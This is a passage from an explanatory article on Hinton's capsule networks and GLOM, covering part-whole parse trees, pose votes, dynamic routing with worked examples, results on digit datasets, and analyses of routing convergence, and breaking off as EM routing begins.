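# Capsule Networks and GLOM: Neural Networks in Which Wholes Explain Their Parts

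## The problem: representing wholes and parts in a network with fixed wiring

Capsule networks are neural networks that represent an image as a hierarchy of objects and their parts. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and for many years also at Google, developed most of the designs with various collaborators from 2011 onwards. In 2021 he proposed a successor, GLOM, to represent the same kind of hierarchy with a different mechanism. In both, a whole such as a face counts as present when it accounts for the positions and orientations of its parts.

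An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit computes a number, its activity, from the activities of the units that feed it, and a weight on each connection sets how much that input counts. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, and every image runs through the same connections. Such a network can label a photograph "face" even if nothing inside it obviously corresponds to the nose, the mouth or the relation between them. Capsules were an attempt to represent that structure in a form people could identify. *Learning with Capsules*, a survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), lists interpretable representations among the field's goals.

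### A different tree for every image

Linguists use parse trees to show how words group into phrases and phrases into a sentence. Images can be described with similar trees. A street scene contains people, a person has a face, the face has eyes, and an eye has a pupil. Each part has a single parent in the tree because, if objects are opaque, a part belongs to at most one thing.

The tree of wholes and parts changes with the image. A portrait needs one face node, while a photograph of a football crowd needs hundreds, and the links between nodes differ too. An ordinary computer program handles this easily. It sets aside memory for each node and stores the node's properties there, along with pointers, which are the memory addresses of the node's parent and children. For the next image, it builds another tree in the same memory.

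A neural network cannot allocate neurons as needed to represent the nodes of an image's parse tree. What a neuron does depends on its incoming and outgoing weights, and, as Hinton (2021) points out in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, real neurons cannot completely change those weights quickly. A neuron that detects mouths cannot represent a bicycle wheel a tenth of a second later. Letting one neuron's activity switch the connection between two others on and off makes the links of the tree flexible, but it does not supply neurons for the nodes. An older family of statistical models avoided the difficulty by using one fixed tree for every image, with high nodes controlling large blocks of pixels. This made the computations easy, but Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh objected in *Learning to Parse Images* that a tree that is the same for every image cannot be the parse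 tree of any particular one.

In a capsule network, the designer sets aside in advance a small group of neurons, called a capsule, for each type of part that might appear in each region of the image. Each image activates only a few of these capsules, and an iterative procedure called routing chooses the links between the active ones. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) compare the result to a sculpture carved from a rock, because all the possible nodes are there from the start and the image determines which of them remain.

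Allocating capsules by type of part uses many neurons and has two other drawbacks. First, a capsule can describe only one instance of its part at a time, so it cannot correctly describe two noses close together in the same region. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, conceded that this is a serious weakness, but noted that the difficulty people have with closely packed shapes, known as "crowding", suggests that they may share it. Second, someone has to decide which types exist, for example whether a car's headlight and a person's eye are the same part. Hinton observed in 2021 that either answer is bad. If one capsule covers both, its activation no longer indicates whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network cannot exploit the similarity between how a headlight fits into a car and how an eye fits into a face. GLOM avoids the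 choice by assigning neurons to image locations instead of to types of part.

### Poses and votes

A capsule outputs a vector or matrix that represents whether one entity is present and what its properties are. The most important property is the entity's pose, meaning its position, orientation and scale relative to the camera, because the network uses pose to check parts against wholes. Capsules can also encode deformation, colour or lighting.

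When the camera moves, the pose of everything in view changes, but the relation between a rigid object's coordinate frame and the frames of its parts stays the same. The check relies on this fixed relation, called the part-whole transformation, which a capsule network stores in its weights.

A face drawn in two dimensions can have its own coordinate frame, with the origin at the nose and the mouth 2 units below it. Suppose an image contains an upright nose at pixel (50, 40) and an upright mouth at (50, 60), both at a scale of 10 pixels per unit, with y increasing downwards as is usual for images. The nose is at the face's origin, so it predicts that the origin is at (50, 40). The mouth is 2 units, or 20 pixels, below the origin, so it also predicts (50, 40). Each prediction is called a vote. The two votes agree in position, scale and orientation, which is good reason to activate the face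 capsule with that pose.

If the mouth is moved sideways to (80, 60), both parts are still present and well formed. But the mouth now votes for a face at (80, 40), three face units to the right of the nose's vote, so the votes disagree and the evidence for a face is gone. A detector that only checked whether each feature was present would accept both pictures. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this the Picasso problem.

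Then put the mouth back and turn the whole face a quarter turn clockwise about the nose. The mouth moves to (30, 40), and its capsule now encodes a rotated mouth. In general the mouth's vote for the position of the face is

vote = mouth position − s · R · (0, 2)

where s is the mouth's scale and R is the rotation that its orientation implies. A clockwise quarter turn takes (0, 2) to (−2, 0). The vote is therefore (30, 40) − 10 · (−2, 0) = (50, 40), the same as the nose's. Nobody had to store a second fact about sideways faces. The pair (0, 2) was enough, provided that the mouth capsule got the mouth's orientation right.

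In 2011, Hinton and colleagues gave a general test for whether two parts make up a whole. The pose of part A is a matrix T_A, and the transformation that relates A to the whole C is T_AC. The product T_A T_AC is A's vote for the pose of C, and the vote of another part B is T_B T_BC. If the two votes match, A and B are in the right relation to make up C, and the average of the votes gives C's pose. The test is stricter when the pose contains more numbers, because two unrelated parts may agree on one number by chance but will seldom agree on four or six.

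The usual terms for this distinction are invariance and equivariance. A function f is invariant to a transformation T of the image x if f(T(x)) = f(x), so transforming the input does not change the output. It is equivariant if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), so transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. In the example, the stored pair (0, 2) is invariant, and ideally so is the answer to whether there is a face. The poses are equivariant. Capsule networks aim for invariant weights and equivariant activities.

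The face example is an easy case for the method because a nose and a mouth both have an obvious orientation. An eye drawn as a circle has none, and whether it lies to the left or the right of the nose depends on which eye it is. Its vote for the face is therefore uncertain in some respects and precise in others, which a single point like (50, 40) cannot express. Hinton later listed this as one of the problems with the earlier capsule models.

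### Two senses in which a whole explains its parts

In recognition, each part votes for a pose of the face. When the votes cluster, the face explains its parts in the sense that one face in one pose is why they agree. In generation, the face predicts its parts. Given an upright face at (50, 40) with scale 10, the stored relation predicts a mouth at (50, 60), and the face explains the mouth to the extent that the mouth is really there. The lecture slides *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, by Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, include one diagram in which the mouth and nose agree on the pose of the face and another in which the pose of the face predicts the poses of the mouth and nose.

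Recognition and generation use the same geometry but are sensitive to different errors. Suppose a scarf hides the mouth. In recognition, the nose and eyes still agree, so the missing vote does little harm. In generation, the face predicts a mouth that does not appear, and the model has to account for its absence. However, generation has an advantage for learning, because the error in the predicted parts can be measured without labelling the image. Capsule designs have used both, so what it means for a network to have "explained" an image depends on which one is used.

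Wholes compete to explain the same parts. In probability theory, "explaining away" means that once one cause accounts for a piece of evidence, that evidence no longer supports another cause. Wet grass suggests rain until one learns that the sprinkler was on. In an image, the loop of an 8 looks much like a 0, so a system that scores every digit separately may report both.

Hinton and colleagues made this precise in the probabilistic models they called credibility networks. Let s_j be 1 if a candidate parent j is present and 0 if it is absent. The prior probability that j is the parent of pixel i is

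π_ij = c_ij s_j / Σ_k c_ik s_k

where c_ij is a learned weight. The shares sum to 1, so each pixel has one unit of belonging to distribute. If parent j inks the pixel with probability p_ij, the chance of finding ink there is the average of the p_ij, weighted by these shares. Some made-up numbers show the effect. Say that an 8 and a 0 would each ink a pixel of the loop with probability 0.9, that the background would do so with probability 0.1, and that the background has only a tiny weight once a digit is present. Adding a 0 to an empty interpretation raises the probability of the inked pixel from 0.1 to about 0.9, which is strong support. Adding a 0 to an interpretation that already contains the 8 leaves it at about 0.9, and the loop offers the 0 no support at all.

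Sabour and colleagues describe the same effect in a trained capsule network. In an image of an 8 overlapping a 1, the loop of the 8 did not activate the capsule for 0. They attribute this to the network having already assigned the loop to the 8. The theory predicts this, but the explanation is their interpretation of one image.

### From a wire cube to the first capsules

The psychological work came first. In *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, Hinton (1979) asked people to imagine a wire cube on a tabletop, turn it until it stood on one corner with the opposite corner directly above, and point to the remaining corners. He tested over twenty people, many of them vision researchers, and one got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often arranged in a square halfway up. The cube has six remaining corners, which form a zigzag ring, alternating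 between one third and two thirds of the height.

His explanation was that people store a cube as a description relative to its own top and bottom, in which the edges are upright or level, rather than as a list of points. That description is useless when the diagonal becomes the vertical axis. The same wire object then divides into different parts, two tripods joined by a zigzag, and hardly anyone has that description ready. The article also gives a more everyday example, in which a person's eyes still look level relative to the face when the head is tilted.

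These were informal demonstrations by one experimenter, with some variation in the wording, and they support less than later papers concluded from them. In 2021 Hinton cited the 1979 article as strong evidence that people assign coordinate frames to parts and wholes and represent the transformation between them. In the article itself, he argued only for intrinsic directions. He doubted that people commit to a full coordinate system, and he could find no sign that the choice of origin affects what they see. A capsule's pose includes a position, so it needs an origin, and that part of the design comes more from computer graphics than from the cube demonstrations.

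Two years later, Hinton's *A Parallel Computation That Assigns Canonical Object-Based Frames of Reference* sketched a network that could find an object's frame of reference. One set of units encodes features relative to the retina, another encodes them relative to the object, and each "mapping" unit stands for a possible relation between the two frames. Every pairing of a retinal feature with an object feature of the same kind votes for one mapping by adding activity to its unit. If the object is in view, the correct pairings all add to the same unit while the mistaken ones scatter across others, so the right mapping collects the largest total. The network could handle only one object at a time because all objects had to share the same mapping units.

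In *TRAFFIC*, Zemel, Mozer and Hinton (1989) stored the fixed relation between a feature's reference frame and the object's reference frame in the network's weights, which let the network recognise several two-dimensional shapes in parallel. Ten years later, Hinton and colleagues wrote that this model handled viewpoint well but had no good inference procedure for deeper hierarchies, and no systematic way for competing objects to share the modules that recognise their parts.

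Their credibility networks addressed the competition. They trained a small network on single handwritten digits from four classes, then tested it on 120 images of two digits lying exactly on top of each other, which it had not seen in training. Its error rate was 21.7%, a respectable result for a network with 64 units in its middle layer. Teh, one of the authors, took the same test and got 19.2% wrong. The tested version had parse trees but left out the variables for pose, so it lacked the geometry that TRAFFIC had included. TRAFFIC, however, had no good way of building the trees.

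Both approaches also assumed that something would supply the first parts and their poses, which pixels lack. The 2011 paper by Hinton and colleagues, which set out capsules under that name, dealt with how to get these parts from pixels. Its transforming autoencoder receives an image together with a known shift, say two pixels to the right, and has to produce the shifted image. Each capsule uses the input to compute x, y, and a probability p that its entity is present. The network adds the known shift to x and y, and the capsule uses the new values to generate its contribution to the output, scaled by p. During training, the network can get the output right only if x and y behave like real coordinates, and nobody has to decide in advance what each capsule should detect.

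Thirty such capsules learned to do this on handwritten digits. Shifting a digit by three pixels changed a capsule's x output by the corresponding amount, except near the edge of its range. Using nine outputs in a 3 × 3 matrix extended the method to rotation, scaling and shearing, and preliminary experiments on stereo images of cars extended it to three dimensions. The method requires the transformation to be known, which the paper compares to the brain's information about its own eye movements. The paper also describes how a mouth and a nose could vote for a face, but the trained network had only first-level capsules and none for faces.

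### The case against convolutional networks

Capsules were meant to improve on convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner applies everywhere. Its layers of detectors are usually separated by pooling layers, which replace each small neighbourhood of outputs with one number, typically the largest. Pooling leaves fewer outputs for the next layer to process and makes them insensitive to small shifts in the image.

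Hinton disliked pooling for years. The 2011 paper argues that a few rounds of pooling leave the positions of high-level features so uncertain that a network cannot compute the precise relation between a nose and a mouth, which it needs to tell people's faces apart. The slides by Hinton and colleagues call convolutional networks "doomed", but acknowledge that overlapping the pools helps. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), a digest of his Reddit question-and-answer session, quotes him calling pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster".

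By 2021, Hinton was describing three "perceived" deficiencies of CNNs that had motivated capsules. The first was that pooling is meant to make activities invariant, when the weights should be invariant instead. The second was that CNNs need a great many training examples to handle new viewpoints, whereas computer graphics needs only a linear operation on an explicit pose. Sabour and colleagues had made a stronger claim: each further kind of variation multiplies the number of detectors or labelled images a CNN requires, so the total grows exponentially. The third was that a unit in a CNN compares incoming activities with fixed weights, but finding out whether two votes agree requires comparing activities with each other.

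Hinton withdrew the first of these criticisms. He wrote that the deficiency is "only apparent" and rests on a misunderstanding of how CNNs represent position. Even if a layer's grid points lie 8 pixels apart after pooling, the layer can locate a nose more precisely than that. Each grid point has many channels, and a channel's activity can rise smoothly as the nose moves from one side of the cell to the other, which encodes its position to a fraction of the spacing. Position that was place-coded, by which unit is active, becomes rate-coded, by how active the unit is. The grid spacing does limit how many noses the layer can represent separately.

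The retraction is odd because the 2017 paper credits capsules with this same shift from place-coding to rate-coding at higher levels of the hierarchy, and criticizes max-pooling for discarding positions. The argument shows what the channels of a CNN can hold, but whether ordinary training makes them hold it is an empirical question. A year after the retraction, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues still wrote that pooling discards information about pose, and cited experiments in which CNNs classified images by texture where people rely on shape.

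Hinton also softened the other two arguments. He wrote that CNNs do not appear to use the fixed relation between part and whole, but that they quite possibly learn something like it. He now thought a simple matrix inadequate for poses, because perception, unlike graphics, has to represent uncertainty. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, already multiply activities by activities in their attention mechanism, so a designer can get the benefit of matching without capsules. Only the argument from viewpoint still separates the two camps. If it is right, a network with explicit poses should need fewer examples and perform better on angles it has never seen.

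### The test images

Most of the evidence on capsules comes from a handful of small datasets.

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- MultiMNIST, which Sabour and colleagues generated from it, lays one digit over another of a different class, with the boxes around the two overlapping by 80% on average.
- affNIST applies small random affine transformations (shifts, rotations, scalings and shears) to MNIST digits, usually to test networks that have trained only on shifted ones.
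- smallNORB consists of 96 × 96 grey-scale stereo images of objects under varying viewpoint and lighting.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with backgrounds far more varied than anything in the other four.

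## Routing by agreement in the 2017 capsule network

The transforming autoencoder of 2011 could recover the poses of parts from pixels, but it had no layer for wholes. In 2017 Sabour and colleagues added one, along with a procedure for matching parts to wholes. Their network, CapsNet, takes an image of a handwritten digit and computes ten vectors, one for each digit class. The length of each vector represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction describes the digit's shape and position. They presented this design as one fairly simple way to build capsules among many possible ones.

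### From pixels to votes

The first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer. It applies 256 feature detectors, each 9 × 9 pixels, at every position in the 28 × 28 image and replaces negative results with zero. The output is a 20 × 20 grid with 256 numbers at each point.

The second layer is also convolutional, but it groups its outputs into capsules. Its detectors again cover 9 × 9 grid points and move two points at a time, which leaves a 6 × 6 grid. At each of the 36 points, the layer computes 256 numbers and divides them into 32 capsules of 8 numbers each. That makes 1,152 "primary" capsules, which are the network's parts. Each of the 32 types of capsule uses the same weights at every grid point, as in any convolutional layer. The network has no pooling.

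The network has no predefined set of parts. Each primary capsule takes input from a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, more than a third of the image, so a part can be half a digit or a single stroke.

Every primary capsule i then votes for every digit capsule j. If u_i is the capsule's output of 8 numbers, its vote is

û_ij = W_ij u_i

where W_ij is a learned matrix that turns 8 numbers into 16. There are 1,152 × 10 = 11,520 of these matrices, and they hold about 1.5 million of the network's 6.8 million weights (the decoder described below adds another 1.4 million). A part that is probably absent has a short output vector, so its votes are short too and have little effect.

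In the face example, the mouth's vote came from a known offset and rotation. Here, training has to find a matrix that produces the vote. The eight numbers need not be a position, an angle and a scale, since capsule designs, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note, do not constrain learned poses to be interpretable geometric forms. The last layer also no longer shares weights across positions. If the network learns that a hook in the top left suggests a 2, it has to learn separately what the same hook suggests two cells to the right.

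### The routing loop

The network now has 11,520 votes and has to decide how much each one counts. It keeps a number b_ij, called a logit, for every pair of part and whole, and for each new image it runs this loop:

1. Set every b_ij to 0.
2. Turn the logits of each part into coupling coefficients: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik), where k runs over all the wholes.
3. Add up the weighted votes for each whole: s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij.
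4. Squash the total: v_j = (‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²)) · (s_j / ‖s_j‖).
5. Add the agreement to each logit: b_ij ← b_ij + û_ij · v_j. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 uses a softmax, so each part's shares are positive and sum to 1. Step 4 keeps the total's direction and changes only its length, so that the length can represent a probability. Lengths of 0.5, 1 and 3 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The scalar product in step 5 is large when the vote points the same way as the whole's current output, and negative when it points the opposite way.

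Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes. On the first pass all logits are equal, so each part sends a tenth of its output to each digit regardless of the image. A network that makes only one pass never uses the agreements from step 5, so "one routing iteration" in their results means no routing and is a useful control.

The starting logits can also be learned, which would give a part larger initial weights for some wholes before the image is processed. On MNIST, equal starting logits were good enough. There is no routing between the first two layers because the first layer's outputs are single numbers, which have no direction to compare for agreement.

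### Three parts and two wholes

One of the paper's reviewers asked for an example of how routing suppresses a part that disagrees with the others. In a small example, three parts each vote for two wholes, A and B. All three vote (1, 0) for A, but for B they vote (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

In the first pass, each part gives half of its output to each whole. A's total is 0.5 · (3, 0) = (1.5, 0), and squashing gives it a length of 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69. The first two votes for B cancel, which leaves a total of (0, 0.5) and a squashed length of 0.25/1.25 = 0.20.

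Next come the agreements. All three votes for A have a scalar product of 0.69 with A's output. B's output is (0, 0.2), so the first two votes for B score 0 and the third scores 0.2. After the update, parts 1 and 2 each give A a share of

e^0.69 / (e^0.69 + e^0) ≈ 0.67

and part 3 gives A a share of e^0.69 / (e^0.69 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.62. In the second pass A's total is therefore about (1.95, 0), with a length of 0.79. B is left with 0.38 of the third vote, and its length falls to 0.13. A third pass continues the trend.

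| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts 1 and 2 that goes to A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Share of part 3 that goes to A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Length of A | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Length of B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

No weight changed during routing. Part 3 stays a little more attached to B than the other parts do, but only because their votes cancelled, leaving part 3's own vote as B's output. A part's vote always contributes to the output it is compared with, so some of the agreement is with itself. This matters a lot with three parts and much less with 1,152.

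The example also shows a limitation. If every part's output changes sign, so do every vote and every total. Each agreement is a product of two numbers that have both flipped, so the agreements stay the same, and so do the shares. The wholes then point the other way but keep the same lengths, and the classification uses only length. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2019), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, prove this for any number of passes and layers. A network built this way cannot even learn whether a single number is positive or negative. Peer and colleagues fix this by adding a learned constant to each total in step 3. The 2017 paper mentions no such constant, though they say their fix follows its original implementation. They argue that the problem does not affect the first capsule layer, whose inputs they take to be positive, and that it gets worse as layers are added.

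### Competition between wholes

The softmax in step 2 runs over the wholes, so the wholes compete for each part, and a larger weight for one whole leaves less for the others. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) contrasts this with attention in transformers, where the competition runs in the opposite direction. There, the inputs compete for the attention of the unit that reads them, and every unit can give the same input its full weight.

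This is how routing produces explaining away. If B were the only whole in the example, each part would give it its full vote. B's total would be (0, 1) and its length 0.5, a fairly strong sign that B is present. With A available, the length is 0.20 after one pass and 0.05 after three. The drop from 0.5 to 0.20 comes from splitting each vote in half, which would happen whatever the votes for A were. Only the further drop to 0.05 depends on the parts agreeing about A.

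The same thing should happen to the 0 in the loop of an 8. Because the 8 also gets support from its other loop, its output is longer and its agreements are larger, so its share of the parts that would form the 0 grows on each pass. The explaining away is only partial, because a softmax never gives any whole a share of exactly zero.

To test how the network interpreted overlapping digits, Sabour and colleagues had its decoder try to draw digits that were not in the image. Given a 5 on top of a 0, the network could not reconstruct a 7, even though some of the strokes could have been parts of a 7, so it was evidently not just fitting each digit to the ink separately. When digits overlapped very heavily, it assigned the same pixel to both, which is correct because both had ink there. This is possible because the digits compete for parts rather than pixels.

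Yang, Li and Yu (2021) object in *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* that shares are always positive, so a part can never count against a whole. A detector that finds a sharp corner, for instance, should be able to lower the probability of a 0. Although shares are always positive, votes can oppose each other. In the example, part 2's vote for B cancels part 1's and makes B shorter. A part can therefore count against a whole by voting for a different pose, but it has no direct way to vote that the whole is absent.

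### Two losses

Routing has no effect on the matrices W_ij. Training sets them, along with the convolutional weights, by minimising a loss on labelled images. For each digit class k the margin loss is

L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − ‖v_k‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, ‖v_k‖ − 0.1)²

where T_k is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it is not. A digit that is present costs nothing once its vector is longer than 0.9, and an absent digit costs nothing while its vector is shorter than 0.1. Most classes are absent from any one image, and the factor of 0.5 keeps them from shrinking all ten vectors early in training. Each class has its own loss, so two digits can be present at once, though not two of the same class.

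If A is the correct answer in the example above, the loss after one pass is (0.9 − 0.69)² + 0.5 · (0.20 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.048. After two passes it is about 0.012. Routing has made the answer more decisive, but training could also do this by finding better matrices for a network that makes a single pass. Later experiments that removed the routing bear directly on whether it adds anything that training alone could not.

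The second loss measures reconstruction error. During training, the network sets every digit vector except the correct one to zero and passes the result to a decoder, a small network of three fully connected layers trained to reconstruct the original image. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, summed over all pixels. It is multiplied by 0.0005 before being added to the margin loss, which keeps it from dominating training. An accurate reconstruction depends on the digit's slant, width and stroke thickness, so the digit capsule has to encode them. Changing one of the capsule's 16 numbers and decoding the result gives some idea of what that number represents.

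The decoder generates the image's pixels directly from the whole digit. Nothing in the network predicts a part's pose from the pose of its whole, so CapsNet explains parts only in the recognition sense.

### Results on digits

Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet on MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels and compared it with a CNN of three convolutional and two fully connected layers. They tried to keep the amount of computation similar, but the CNN had 35.4 million weights and CapsNet had 8.2 million. For MultiMNIST, they used a different CNN with two convolutional layers and gradually widened it until its accuracy stopped improving. The resulting CNN had 24.56 million weights, compared with 11.36 million for the capsule network.

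| Network | Routing passes | Reconstruction loss | MNIST error | MultiMNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | none | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| CapsNet | 1 | no | 0.34% | not reported |
| CapsNet | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| CapsNet | 3 | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| CapsNet | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

On MNIST, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for the baseline CNN, or 25 mistakes against 39 in 10,000 images. Routing explains little of this difference. Without the reconstruction loss, three routing passes did no better than one (0.35% and 0.34%, averaged over three training runs whose results varied by about 0.03 points). With the reconstruction loss, three passes made four fewer mistakes than one. The decoder made a larger difference than routing did, and the CNN had no decoder. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the decoder helps routing by forcing the capsules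 to encode pose. The results fit that explanation, but a difference of four images is weak evidence for it.

MultiMNIST gives much better evidence for routing. With the same architecture and losses, the capsule network misclassifies 7.5% of the overlapping pairs after one routing pass and 5.2% after three. Explaining away should also matter most on this task. The comparison with the CNN's 8.1% is less fair, because the capsule network was also trained to reconstruct each digit separately. Its training targets therefore included images of the individual digits, while the CNN's were only the labels. We can't tell how much this extra information helped without results from a capsule network trained on labels alone.

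For the affNIST test, they trained both kinds of network on digits placed at random on a 40 × 40 background. They stopped training the capsule network early, when it reached 99.23% on the ordinary test digits, to match the CNN's 99.22%. Without this match, a higher affNIST score might only have meant that one network was the better classifier overall. On affNIST's transformed digits, the capsule network got 79% right and the CNN 66%. The gap supports the first capsule papers' argument about viewpoint. It does not show that routing is responsible, because they reported no affNIST result for a capsule network with a single routing pass.

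### Results on other images, and the problem of clutter

The same architecture reached an error of 2.7% on smallNORB, close to the best published result of 2.56%. A smaller version reached 4.3% on photographs of house numbers after training on only 73,257 of them. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of seven networks had an error of 10.6%, about what CNNs achieved when researchers first applied them to the dataset several years earlier. A single network with dynamic routing does considerably worse, with an error of 15.3% according to Yang and colleagues.

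Sabour and colleagues blamed the backgrounds. They wrote that a capsule network "likes to account for everything in the image", a drawback they say it shares with generative models. The softmax may explain this. MNIST backgrounds are black, so the capsules that cover them can stay almost inactive. In a photograph of a horse, the grass and sky activate capsules too, and the softmax makes each capsule's shares sum to 1. With only ten classes, a capsule activated by grass has to send its output to some mixture of horses, ships and trucks.

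They gave the softmax an eleventh option, "none of the above", to which a part could send its output without supporting any class. This helped, but they thought capsules do better when they can model the clutter than when they can only discard it, and that CIFAR-10's backgrounds are too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) likewise concludes that intricate backgrounds and complex objects need larger networks. As capsule networks grow, storing all the votes soon takes a lot of memory.

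The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which would have required comparing the same objects with and without backgrounds. CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many other ways. Horses vary more than 7s do, and two convolutional layers may be too few to find useful parts in a photograph. A reviewer of the paper by Sabour and colleagues pointed out that clutter also strains the assumption of one entity per location. The reviewer offered to change their vote if the robustness found on affNIST also appeared on CIFAR-10, but the published paper has no such experiment. There is also some evidence against the explanation. The 2018 capsule network by Hinton and colleagues, which uses a different routing procedure, had an error of 2.6% on a version of smallNORB with jittered objects and added backgrounds, slightly better than the previous record of 2.7%.

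### What the loop optimises

Another reviewer asked for a proof that the routing loop converges, but the published paper contains measurements instead. After 500 rounds of training on MNIST, the logits changed by 0.007 on average in the second pass and by 0.00001 in the fifth. These figures are hard to reconcile with the loop as printed, in which a logit keeps growing as long as the part agrees with an active whole.

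Convergence would be easier to reason about if each pass reduced some quantity, as each step of gradient descent reduces a loss. A year later, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst doubted that any such sensible quantity existed. They also thought the squashing function was too arbitrary, which was part of why they replaced the procedure.

Wang and Liu (2018), in *An Optimization View on Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, found a partial answer. They showed that most of the loop minimises

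−Σ_ij w_j c_ij (û_ij · d_j) + KL(C ‖ C_old)

where d_j is the direction of whole j's output and w_j its length. The first term rewards a part for giving its share to wholes that point the same way as its vote, much as a clustering algorithm assigns points to the nearest cluster. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new shares have moved from the old ones, and it keeps each pass from changing them too abruptly. With the lengths w_j held fixed, steps 2 and 3 and the update of the logits all follow from this formula. But the loop also recomputes the lengths on every pass, and the formula does not explain that step.

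Wang and Liu therefore designed a variant that computes the lengths only once, at the end, and pulls the shares towards equality rather than towards their previous values. They tested it on images of three simple shapes at random positions, which the network had to separate by grouping pixels without labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, their variant scored 0.82 after three passes and the original scored 0.65. After fifteen passes the scores were 0.91 and 0.88, so the original's disadvantage was mainly that it needed more passes. This was one small experiment on artificial images, but it is a rare case in which more passes help.

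Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, supply the missing piece. The loop reduces

Ψ = −Σ_j (‖s_j‖ − arctan ‖s_j‖)

and the squashing function turns out to be exactly what makes this work. The derivative of z − arctan z is z²/(1 + z²), which is the squashed length. The gradient of ‖s_j‖ − arctan ‖s_j‖ with respect to the total s_j is therefore the output v_j, and its derivative with respect to the share c_ij is û_ij · v_j, the agreement. Adding the agreement to the logit is a step downhill on Ψ, and the softmax then turns the logits back into shares that sum to 1.

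Ye and colleagues prove that each pass lowers Ψ by at least the sum of the squared changes in the shares. In the worked example, Ψ falls by 0.32 between the first pass and the second, from −0.55 to −0.87, and the squared changes add up to 0.14. Since Ψ cannot fall forever, the changes in the shares must eventually shrink toward zero. So the loop does have an objective, contrary to what its inventors believed, but it may not be a sensible one. Ψ rewards long totals and contains no penalty for a part that fits its whole badly. For short totals, z − arctan z is roughly z³/3, so two wholes of length 0.5 lower Ψ far less than one of length 1. The loop therefore lowers Ψ by concentrating votes on the wholes that already have most of them.

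The loop heads toward a corner of the set of possible shares, where each part gives everything to a single whole, because Ψ is concave and a concave function on such a set takes its lowest value at a corner. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already reached the same conclusion from the update rule. The rule multiplies each share by exp(agreement) and then rescales, so the shares can stop changing only if all the wholes that still receive something from a part agree with it equally well. Such ties are unlikely, and without one the leading whole keeps gaining until its share is 1. In their experiments, ten passes left most shares at 0 and a few at 1.

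Paik and colleagues call this polarisation and treat it as a defect, because a network that commits every part completely cannot express doubt. But a parse tree in which each part has exactly one parent is also a set of zeros and ones. If the loop ran to the end, it would produce the kind of tree that capsules were supposed to find, though not necessarily the right one, because the winner depends on which whole had the early lead. Yang and colleagues argue that a related problem arises in the first rounds of training, when the most active whole is often the wrong one but routing still assigns the parts to it more strongly.

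In practice, researchers stop the routing early. Sabour and colleagues found that more passes tend to cause overfitting, and Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) report in *REM* that extra passes help only networks with few parameters. Three passes may not move the shares far. A digit capsule reaches a length of 0.9 when its total input has length 3. If 1,152 parts contributed equally with shares of 0.1, each vote would need to contribute only 0.026 in the right direction, and the resulting agreement of 0.023 would raise a share from 0.100 to about 0.102. Real votes are less even, and the shares of the parts that matter most will move further. Still, Renzulli and colleagues found that the shares in trained networks typically have similar values, so the routing is far from assigning each part to a single parent.

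## EM routing: wholes as clusters that account for their parts' votes

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* addresses three faults that Hinton and colleagues found in the 2017 routing. The 2017 routing represented the probability that a whole is present by the length of a vector, so it needed the squashing function. It measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is so close to 1 for small angles that a fairly good agreement and an excellent one get almost the same score. It also needed n² weights to turn one pose of n numbers into another.

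Each capsule in the new design has a 4 × 4 pose matrix M and a separate activation a, between 0 and 1, that indicates whether its entity is present. Part i's vote for whole j is V_ij = M_i W_ij, where W_ij is a learned 4 × 4 matrix, so each part-whole transformation takes 16 weights instead of 256. Computer graphics uses 4 × 4 matrices because a single one can express rotation, scaling, shear and translation in three dimensions, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain in their survey.

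### Fitting Gaussians to the votes

The routing procedure treats votes as points and wholes as clusters of points. Each whole is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a variance in each of the pose's 16 dimensions. The means give the pose of the whole, and the variances measure how much the votes for it differ. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard algorithm for fitting several Gaussians without knowing in advance which point belongs to which. It alternates between estimating the memberships and refitting the Gaussians.

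For each image, and for each pair of adjacent layers, the network runs this loop:

1. Split each part equally among the wholes, so that every share R_ij is 1 divided by the number of wholes.
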